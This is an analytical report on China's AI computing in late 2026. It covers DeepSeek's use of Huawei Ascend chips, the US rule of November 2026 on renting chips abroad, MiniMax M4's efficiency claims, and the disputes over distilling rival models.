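The Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing several unnamed industry sources, reported on 3 November 2026 that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference. A person close to DeepSeek told a Chinese news portal that close cooperation with Ascend and other domestic chips was one of the company's priorities for the year (凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026)).

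DeepSeek should have enough chips to try. A tenth of the 160,000 950DTs planned for its data centre in Inner Mongolia could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about 23 days at 30 percent utilisation, if most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. But DeepSeek did not achieve a stable training run in 2025, and more chips make stability harder. The plan is worth taking seriously, though DeepSeek has changed course on Ascend before.

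### Support on the day of release

Several Chinese chipmakers had V4 running on the day it came out, which the industry calls "Day 0" adaptation, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. TrendForce adds that most suppliers other than Nvidia used to need months to do this. Huawei said that three generations of its Ascend products supported both V4 Pro and V4 Flash.

TrendForce calls this the first time domestic chips collectively reached the milestone. That seems too strong, because Huawei and Cambricon had both announced same-day support for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp in September 2025. V4 was a harder test, though, because its attention mechanism was new and the Pro version is more than twice as large as V3.2-Exp.

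Adapting a model of this size to a chip takes time, so chipmakers need access before the release. Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese suppliers a head start of several weeks and had not given Nvidia or its American rival AMD the usual early access. If DeepSeek meant to put Nvidia at a disadvantage, it did not succeed. SemiAnalysis found that two widely used serving programs supported V4-Pro on Nvidia chips at release, mostly without major problems. Nvidia also offered the model on its own platform, with a release date of 23 April (US time).

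Serving V4 at scale took longer than validating it. Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Huawei said in a livestream hours after the release that its 950PR and 950DT both supported V4. But TrendForce reported in June that Huawei did not plan to offer the 950DT on its cloud service until August. DeepSeek said at the release that a shortage of high-end computing was limiting its Pro service, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's 950 supernodes shipped in volume later in the year.

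Outsiders with the hardware can check some of these claims by repeating a benchmark from the open-source project SGLang. The project has published settings for running V4-Flash on 8 or 16 cards of Huawei's A3 series, the generation that uses the 910C. The benchmark uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and targets 50 milliseconds per output token, or 20 tokens a second for each user.

The practice has spread to other developers. Chu reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported SenseNova Loop-9B, a recent model from the AI company SenseTime, on the day it was released. Judging by its name, the model probably has about 9 billion parameters, so it should fit on a single chip, which makes it far easier to support.

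### The DeepInfer figures

The best evidence for large-scale serving on Ascend comes from DeepInfer, the program DeepSeek uses to run its models for customers. DeepSeek first published it on 20 October 2026, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026)). On 1 December it added the code it uses in production on Ascend. In a statement reprinted in 金融界's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), the company said the system was serving large numbers of V4.1-Flash users, with speed and cost-efficiency among the best in the world.

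DeepSeek also released operating data from its 950DT machines. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) has the fullest set:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average input | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Writing speed for one answer | 137.9 tokens per second |
| New input processed per card at full load | 26,030 tokens per second |
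| Revenue per card at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan per hour |

The 277 milliseconds look astonishing for an input as long as a novel, but the machines had already processed nearly all of it. An agent sends the whole conversation again at every step, and only the latest part is new. Here the new part averaged

$$98{,}440 \times (1 - 0.972) \approx 2{,}760 \text{ tokens}$$

At 26,030 tokens per second, one card would need about 0.1 seconds for these, and 3.8 seconds for the whole input if none of it were cached. Actual times may differ because several cards can share a request. The figure is therefore a fair measure of what coding-agent users experience, but someone who uploads a new document of the same length would probably wait several seconds.

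At 890 bytes per token, the cache for the average conversation takes up about 88 megabytes, which is small enough for DeepSeek to keep on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours and load again when the user returns. The cache design of DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much memory per token, so the same conversation would take up 38 gigabytes.

At a writing speed of 138 tokens per second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about seven seconds. That speed is for a single answer, and a card works on many at once, so the figure doesn't measure the card's total output.

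If a card earned 118 yuan (about $17.60) in revenue every hour of the year, it would bring in just over a million yuan. DeepSeek would have to use that income to pay for the card, the server and network around it, electricity, staff and the training of the model. The card also earns nothing when it is idle or serving people who use DeepSeek's chatbot for free. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the data cover only two hours on 1 December. They therefore don't show how busy the cards are in an average week. However, the revenue figure is based on DeepSeek's lower, off-peak prices, so the same work would earn more at other times.

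In March 2025 DeepSeek calculated that its models could earn $562,027 a day on Nvidia H800s that would cost $87,072 a day to rent. It said its actual revenue was substantially lower, partly because most of its services were free. By the same method, an H800 could earn about $13 an hour. Comparing this with the figure for the 950DT doesn't show that the 950DT is the better chip, because the models and prices were different.

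DeepInfer allows a fair comparison of Nvidia and Huawei chips by running the same model on both. Chu reports from DeepSeek's code page that the same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell generation and Huawei's Ascend 950. The published version handles offline inference, in which the user submits a batch of prompts and waits for the results. An outside laboratory could therefore measure speed on both chips, although it couldn't reproduce DeepSeek's live traffic, cache or revenue. The operating figures in the press are all for Huawei machines, so the claim to be in the world's top tier still depends on DeepSeek's own account.

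The live service shows that DeepSeek can serve a leading Chinese model to paying customers on Ascend, which is more than a test on release day could show. One commentator told Chu that the service showed what "training Chinese models on Chinese chips" looks like in practice, but DeepInfer only runs finished models, so it is not evidence about training.

### DeepSeek's ties to the state

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek as a private company in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. Press reports in early 2025 put his stake at about 84 percent and mentioned no state investors of the kind Zhipu has. A later funding round could have changed the ownership by late 2026.

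Officials have shown great interest in DeepSeek since its success in January 2025. That month Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and in February he joined other business leaders at a meeting with President Xi. The Financial Times reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train on Ascend chips, which is stronger evidence of state direction than these meetings. But DeepSeek's return to Nvidia suggests that officials were urging rather than ordering. Beijing has more leverage over chip purchases, as its limits on the H200 showed.

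US officials and politicians describe much closer ties. In April 2025 a House of Representatives committee alleged that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores user data in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. This concern applies to people who use DeepSeek's app or online service, since anyone who downloads the weights and runs them on a private machine doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data.

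In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official pointed to more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the armed forces and defence industry. Reuters couldn't verify these records. Even if they are accurate, they may show only that military organisations use DeepSeek's models, which anyone can do without the company's help. Contracts or custom work by DeepSeek's staff would be much stronger evidence that the company supported the military.

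In February 2026, the American developer Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to train DeepSeek's own models. If true, this would be one company copying from another, which is little evidence about the role of the Chinese state.

DeepSeek didn't respond to Reuters' questions in June 2025, but Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In response to similar concerns abroad, China's foreign ministry has said the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. The American concern is about what Chinese law allows, which the ministry's statement doesn't address.

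## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule, effective three days later, that requires a licence for many of these arrangements.

### How the rentals worked

US export controls covered shipping a chip but not using it from another country. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network did not fall under its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). A Chinese developer could therefore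 upload its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the finished weights.

Chinese companies found it harder to buy chips for their own data centres abroad than to rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 reminding exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A supplier therefore needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but a Malaysian data centre could rent the same chips to that subsidiary without one.

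Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, built a business on this difference. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. ByteDance was also a large user of overseas capacity, a speaker said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of US controls from January 2025. Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information that Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*.

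In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that overseas rentals could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027 (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). BIS published no figure of its own when it announced the rule (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

### What the rule requires

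The rule's text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (It uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, because an executive order tells agencies to do so.)

Under the rule's main provision, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. The location of the customer's office doesn't matter, so ByteDance's staff in Singapore count as a Chinese customer. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

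"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS already used for single chips:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak rate (trillions of operations per second)} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 758 H100s reach the threshold. Cornelißen gives rounded figures of 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

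The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several features that make the provision broader than it looks. The provision counts the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network. An operator whose chips arrived legally needs a licence if it later starts renting too many of them to Chinese customers. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the provision, because BIS has removed the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

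The rule exempts access used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show users. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. Companies that rely on the exemption must report it, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Data-centre operators, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. So the duty to identify cloud customers falls mainly on private companies, many of them outside the United States.

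A separate provision now requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. The requirement applies whoever the final users are, but recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries.

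The provision on foundries affects Chinese companies that design chips but have them made abroad. A foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country that faces the chip restrictions, so more Chinese designs now need an individual licence.

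The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

### Two data centres

Suppose a Japanese company orders 4,000 H100s for a new data centre in Osaka and tells its supplier that it will rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Beijing. The Beijing developer would have access to

$$1{,}000 \times 15{,}800 = 15.8 \text{ million TPP}$$

That is above 12 million, so the supplier needs a licence. If the Japanese company instead plans to rent the developer 500 chips and has no other Chinese customers, the total is 7.9 million and this provision requires no licence. The other 3,500 chips don't count, because the threshold covers only what the data centre provides to Chinese customers.

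If the Beijing developer instead rents 400 chips in Osaka and 400 in a linked data centre in Tokyo, the total is 12.6 million and the supplier needs a licence. If the data centre is in Malaysia, a Japanese operator needs a licence to receive any H100s. An American operator in Malaysia doesn't need that licence, but it would need one to rent 1,000 chips to the Beijing developer.

A developer that stays below the threshold could still run experiments, post-train a model or serve one, but could hardly keep up with competitors in pre-training the largest models. At 30 percent utilisation, 750 H100s could do about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so they would take about four months to do the computation estimated for Xing 4's pre-training and almost 17 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro's.

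### When each part applies

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases the text |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, with a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese customers to obtain a licence |

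BIS gives the last deadline as 90 days after the rule takes effect. The rule gives this time to data centres that were already serving Chinese customers, though Johnson describes it as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. The rule concerns customers from countries under arms embargoes, wherever the data centre is, though his article describes restrictions on data centres in those countries. TechSpot wrote on 18 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, which put the start a day too early.

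### Early reactions

China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). The commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It didn't name any countermeasures, and it also asked for talks. Beijing had reason to avoid an immediate escalation, because President Xi was about to host President Trump at a summit in Shenzhen and a trade truce was due to end in January.

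Chinese technology companies publicly acknowledged the damage. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story.

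Start-ups may suffer more. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but insiders said the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot warned that without overseas chips, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

TSMC reacted fastest among chip companies. AsiaOne reports that it suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered those customers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are much too old for competitive AI accelerators. Nvidia declined to comment on the Chinese companies' plans to buy fewer of its chips.

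John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised BIS for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

### Real dependence, or new customers for Huawei?

Lau's remarks and Moonshot's warning suggest that losing access to Nvidia chips abroad is a serious problem for Chinese developers. It would matter little if Chinese chips were already good enough and plentiful. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told Chan that Chinese AI companies remain "heavily dependent" on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

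The delays are weaker evidence of the rule's effect than they look. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been cutting off Moonshot's access to their models, which it had used for distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company has begun using those firms' models instead. Reuters reported that Zhipu was behind schedule about a week after the rule took effect, when existing data centres still had almost three months to obtain licences. Some operators may have cut off Chinese customers early, but a model due in November was probably late for other reasons too. Companies that miss a deadline also have an interest in blaming the US government.

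Critics of the rule can point to Tencent's plan to shift Nvidia spending to domestic suppliers, and to Lau's expectation that all Chinese companies will rely on domestic chips in the long run. A developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's Ascend chips may not return to Nvidia even if the US relaxes the rule. The shift would also reduce US oversight. When a Chinese developer rents a large Nvidia cluster in Japan, the operator has to identify the developer, and the US government can demand a licence application. If the developer trains the same model on Huawei chips in China, the US government loses that information.

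But Huawei already can't meet demand, so extra orders won't raise its sales much in the short term. The foundry provision could worsen its shortage, because Chinese designers that lose access to TSMC or Samsung will compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity. Huawei lost access to TSMC years ago, though, so the provision mainly hurts its domestic rivals. For 2027, the case for real dependence looks stronger, while the effect on Huawei's sales depends on how quickly China can expand production.

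Better data could settle much of this:

- **Computing power by source.** If Chinese developers' total falls after February 2027 by about as much as they lose in rentals, they depended on the foreign chips. If domestic chips fill the gap within a year, the critics have a stronger case.
- **Deliveries of domestic chips.** Only deliveries above what Huawei and its rivals had planned before November would show that the rule increased their sales, and even then factory improvements could be the cause.
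- **Training records for the delayed models.** These would show whether Zhipu and Moonshot were waiting for chips or for training data. It would help to compare them with developers that lost access to American models but didn't rent chips abroad.
- **Purchases after any licence approvals.** If companies with a licence go back to renting Nvidia chips, the switch to Huawei was temporary.

The companies hold most of this data and publish little of it. BIS should get some information about rentals from licence applications, but none about customers who avoid applying.

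### The limits of enforcement

The licence duty depends on what a supplier or operator knows. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a company can't escape the duty just by not asking. But a Chinese developer could rent chips through a Singaporean intermediary that hides its owner, and a small data centre operator may lack the skill to find out and have little incentive to try. BIS would then have to trace the owners through foreign company records.

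A developer could also rent 500 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. Each site would stay below the threshold, though the total would be 79 million TPP. This wouldn't work well for pre-training one large model, because the chips would need fast links, and linked sites count together towards the threshold. It could work for serving users or running separate experiments, unless BIS treated the arrangement as evasion.

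The recommender exemption is hard to check for a different reason. A GPU can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. An operator would need to examine its customer's work to know which the chips were doing, and many customers rent whole servers so that nobody else can see their data. Monitoring built into the chips might help, but the rule relies on reports.

BIS has limited power over chips that are already abroad. A data centre that continues to serve Chinese customers without a licence after February will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that need new Nvidia chips every year, but less so for those that already have all the chips they want. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

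BIS can also put pressure on governments. The rule mentions import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. But Malaysia and Singapore profit from their data centres, and penalties could push both countries towards Chinese suppliers.

It is also uncertain how willing officials are to enforce the rule. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department must have resisted the rule until the White House forced it to act. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had publicly accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. The rule came days after Nvidia's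 chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, an allegation that Beijing rejects. Political attention was therefore unusually high in November, and BIS will have to keep checking rentals after it fades. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are waiting to see how strictly BIS checks before deciding how much of their Nvidia spending to move.

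## MiniMax M4 and whether efficiency makes up for fewer chips

On 6 December 2026 Yan Junjie, founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave its new model M4 a score of 50 out of 100. He said M4 was probably the best model in China, but limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. According to Chi and Xu, he also said that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. If developers could keep making gains of that size, China's shortage of chips would matter much less.

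M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active, and can take in up to a million tokens. MiniMax launched it on 3 December and promised to publish the weights, but had not done so when *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, appeared a day later. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave M4 47 points on its general index. *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026) reports that this score put it behind eleven closed models and level with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 scored 44.0 on the coding test SWE-Marathon, compared with 73.3 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

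Investors were impressed anyway. MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48 percent after the launch, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026).

### What the 55-fold figure measures

Chi and Xu don't define "overall efficiency". 钛媒体's *MiniMax的加减法，CEO闫俊杰首谈M4背后技术经验及工程优化*, which covers the same speech, gives a much smaller and more specific figure, a fivefold rise in the throughput of MiniMax's reinforcement learning system in two months. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

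The article attributes the fivefold gain to two changes. MiniMax knows in advance which tasks the model will practise, and scheduling the work accordingly added 50 percent. Balancing fast and slow tasks added another 20 percent. Together these give only a 1.8-fold gain (1.5 × 1.2), so even a fivefold gain would require other improvements that the article doesn't list. The fivefold figure is safer to use than the "55", which could be a reporting error or Yan's combination of gains from several parts of the system.

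Whichever number is right, the gain probably came too late to apply to pre-training, the largest stage of training. M4 finished pre-training two months before its release, according to 证券时报's *直击MiniMax伙伴日*, and MiniMax spent the time since then on reinforcement learning.

MiniMax says in its launch post that M4's reinforcement learning took 20 percent as much computing as its pre-training, or a sixth of the two together. If *s* is the share of the work that becomes more efficient and *g* is the gain in that share, the overall gain is

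$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g}$$

With *s* at one sixth, a fivefold gain makes the whole of training 1.15 times as efficient, and a 55-fold gain makes it 1.20 times as efficient. MiniMax could instead keep spending the same amount on reinforcement learning and give the model five times as much practice. That is closer to its plan, since Yan wants to raise reinforcement learning to half of all computing for the next version. (证券时报 reports the current 20 percent as a share of all MiniMax's computing, which is a different measure from the one in the launch post.)

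Another figure from the speech, that only 0.2 percent of the data enters the calculation, describes M4's sparse attention. According to 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, attention in each layer reads at most 2,048 earlier tokens, in 128 blocks of 16. That is 0.2 percent of a million tokens, but 2 percent of 100,000 and all of a short prompt. M4 still uses all 66 billion active parameters for every token, whatever the context length.

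### Moving the cache out of scarce memory

M4's most useful savings for a Chinese developer are in memory. Its attention design shrinks the KV cache per token to a quarter of the previous version's. MiniMax also keeps most of the cache on solid-state drives, which are much cheaper than HBM but much slower. To avoid waiting for the drives, the system predicts which blocks the model will need two layers later and starts loading them.

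DeepSeek uses drives to store caches between a user's requests, whereas M4 reads from drives while it is generating an answer. MiniMax says the loading adds no delay because it happens entirely during other calculations.

In its main demonstration, MiniMax served M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 100 tokens per second for each user. Each chip produced 1,589 tokens per second in total, three times SemiAnalysis's figure for Nvidia's GB300 running Kimi K3.1. MiniMax points out that the 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and 13 percent of its computing power.

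The 13 percent figure is for 4-bit arithmetic. 雷峰网 compares 8-bit rates and puts the 950DT at about 20 percent of the GB300. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who sees only one may misjudge the gap between the chips.

The comparison also changes both the model and the chip, so it doesn't show that the 950DT is the better chip. M4 might be even faster on Nvidia's hardware. Yan seems to think so, since 钛媒体 reports that moving M4 to more advanced chips would triple its throughput again. The result also depends on the speed chosen for the comparison. Above about 130 tokens per second per user, M4 on the 950DT falls behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300, according to *MiniMax M4 출시*.

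M4 is good evidence that model design can make up for weak chips when a company serves long conversations at moderate speed. It is not much evidence about pre-training, because MiniMax names Huawei's 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from Alibaba's T-Head as chips that run M4 rather than chips that trained it.

### Where the saved chips go

More efficient inference can free chips for training. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 of them to serve customers. If serving becomes five times as efficient, it needs only 1,200 chips for the same work. Moving the other 4,800 to training would more than double the 4,000 chips already used there. Reinforcement learning also benefits directly, because about 70 percent of it is inference, in which the model attempts each task before learning from the result.

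Efficiency makes up for fewer chips only if customers don't ask for more. When a price falls by 80 percent and use grows fivefold, the developer needs as many chips as before. Demand for AI agents is growing in this way. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent tasks already dominated inference traffic by August 2026. MiniMax's showpiece for M4 was a web browser that the model wrote in 24 hours with more than 4,000 tool calls (凤凰网科技, *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事*, 2026). Few customers would have paid for such a task at 2024 prices. The extra sales bring in money for more chips, but the developer still has to find someone who can supply them.

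Efficient models can also help Huawei. Every popular model that runs well on Ascend gives companies a reason to buy the chips and engineers a reason to improve the software, which leaves less work for the next developer. Over several years this could reduce developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA, but it doesn't increase the supply of 950DTs in the short term.

### A rival with ten times the chips

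MiniMax publishes many of its methods, which American developers can read. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the predecessor of M4's attention design, and MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) covers the reinforcement learning system.

Suppose developer A has 10,000 chips and developer B has 100,000 of the same kind. Reaching a given capability level takes 6 million chip-days with current methods. Then A discovers a method that needs a fifth of the computing and publishes it, and B adopts it.

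| | A (10,000 chips) | B (100,000 chips) | Ratio | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 600 days | 60 days | 10 | 540 days |
| After the gain | 120 days | 12 days | 10 | 108 days |

B can still do ten times as much as A, and can use its spare capacity to train a better model. But both reach the fixed level sooner, and B's lead at that level shrinks from about a year and a half to three and a half months. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued similarly in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that greater efficiency gives more developers access to a given capability, while those with the most computing power still tend to reach new capabilities first.

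The ratio matters in a race to have the best model, but for a fixed capability that is commercially useful or dangerous, the important thing is when each developer reaches it. US government testers put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, a gap in time that can't be converted directly into a ratio of chips.

The example assumes that B adopts the method at once and gains as much from it as A, but neither is certain. If B ignored the method, A would need 120 days and B would need 60, so the ratio would fall from ten to two. Even a willing rival may have to wait for its next model to use a new attention design. A method that saves HBM also helps a company more if it can't buy enough HBM. But the leading American developers publish few of their own efficiency methods, so Chinese companies that publish theirs may get little in return.

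A better argument for the optimists is that a single training run may need less computing than people assume. 有机大橘子 cites Anthropic as saying that most of its Claude training in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Pre-training M4, with its 66 billion active parameters, on the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵. If those figures are roughly right, typical Claude runs used less than eight times as much as M4's pre-training. American companies' larger advantage would then be in how many experiments they can run, how much reinforcement learning they can do, and how many customers they can serve. Efficiency helps with all three, but having more chips does too.

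### Chinese and American computing power

Chi and Xu report that China's "intelligent computing power" reached 2,592 exaFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. They don't say what numerical precision the figure assumes. It equals about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s if it is for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1.3 million if it is for 8-bit.

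The 16-bit reading is plausible. China added about 1,540 exaFLOPS in the year, and 2.008 million accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, which is about 4 million a year at that rate. That is 0.38 quadrillion operations per second for each accelerator, which matches the 16-bit rate of an Ascend 910B. But much less hardware could produce a similar total if an official combined 16-bit figures for old chips with 4-bit figures for new ones.

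Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Even the larger number for China, 2.6 million, would be only about 17 percent of that, and the world total had grown a good deal by September. In a 2025 study of large AI clusters, Epoch AI put the US share at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent. These shares are rough because the sample covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The study also counted clusters by location, so China's share leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

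The domestic share of China's chips is rising, but its size also depends on the unit of measurement. Reuters, citing the market research firm IDC, reported that Chinese suppliers shipped about 41 percent of the accelerators sold in China in 2025. Many of the Nvidia chips they competed with were H20s, which have about a fifth of the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Huawei's 910C but 25 percent more memory bandwidth. The domestic share would therefore be higher if measured by arithmetic speed than by memory bandwidth, and neither figure would match the 41 percent.

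Spending shows a wider gap than the chip counts:

- Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026, by Bloomberg's count in February.
- ByteDance planned to invest 160 billion yuan, or about $23 billion, in the same year, according to the Financial Times.
- Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years in February 2025, which is about $18 billion a year.

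The four American companies were therefore planning to spend about 16 times as much as the two Chinese ones. The American total includes warehouses and offices, and both countries have other large buyers, so the ratio doesn't measure computing power. But it suggests that the gap will persist. A fivefold gain in efficiency that only Chinese companies had would roughly cancel the five-to-one gap in clusters. To keep that advantage, they would have to keep their methods secret, and MiniMax has already published much of its work on efficiency.

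### Chinese open models abroad

Open weights also help with the chip shortage, because people who download a model run it on their own chips, so MiniMax doesn't need any accelerators to serve them. It also earns nothing from them unless they pay for something else.

Foreign use of Chinese open models has grown quickly. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. Chinese open models made up 1.2 percent of the tokens in late 2024, but about 13 percent on average over the following year and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so the share among ordinary businesses was probably lower. Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese models had 17.1 percent of downloads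 from Hugging Face, the main site for open models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American models.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company's servers may fetch the same model many times. Some published counts are also inconsistent. 凤凰网科技 reports 200 million downloads of MiniMax's video model H3 in two months, or 26 a second, but that rate would give about 137 million downloads in two months.

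Products built on Chinese models are stronger evidence. In March 2026, the American coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) presents a model for office work that the company made by further training Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash. In the company's own tests, the model scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19. Tests designed by the company selling the product could easily favor it, but at 1/63 of the cost, many customers would accept a somewhat worse model.

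This success doesn't necessarily lead users to adopt Chinese chips. Nvidia has published its own version of MiniMax's previous model, M3, and most foreign companies already have Nvidia hardware, so a Chinese model that becomes popular in the United States may well increase Nvidia's sales.

### Learning from rivals' models

Distillation also saves computing. A model trained on another model's answers can learn to answer well without repeating the long search that the original developer carried out. The technique is ordinary when a company uses its own models. MiniMax, for example, trained specialist versions of M4 on 28 kinds of task, then used them to teach a single general model.

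The dispute is about copying models from competitors that forbid it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, and said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a House committee that month. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

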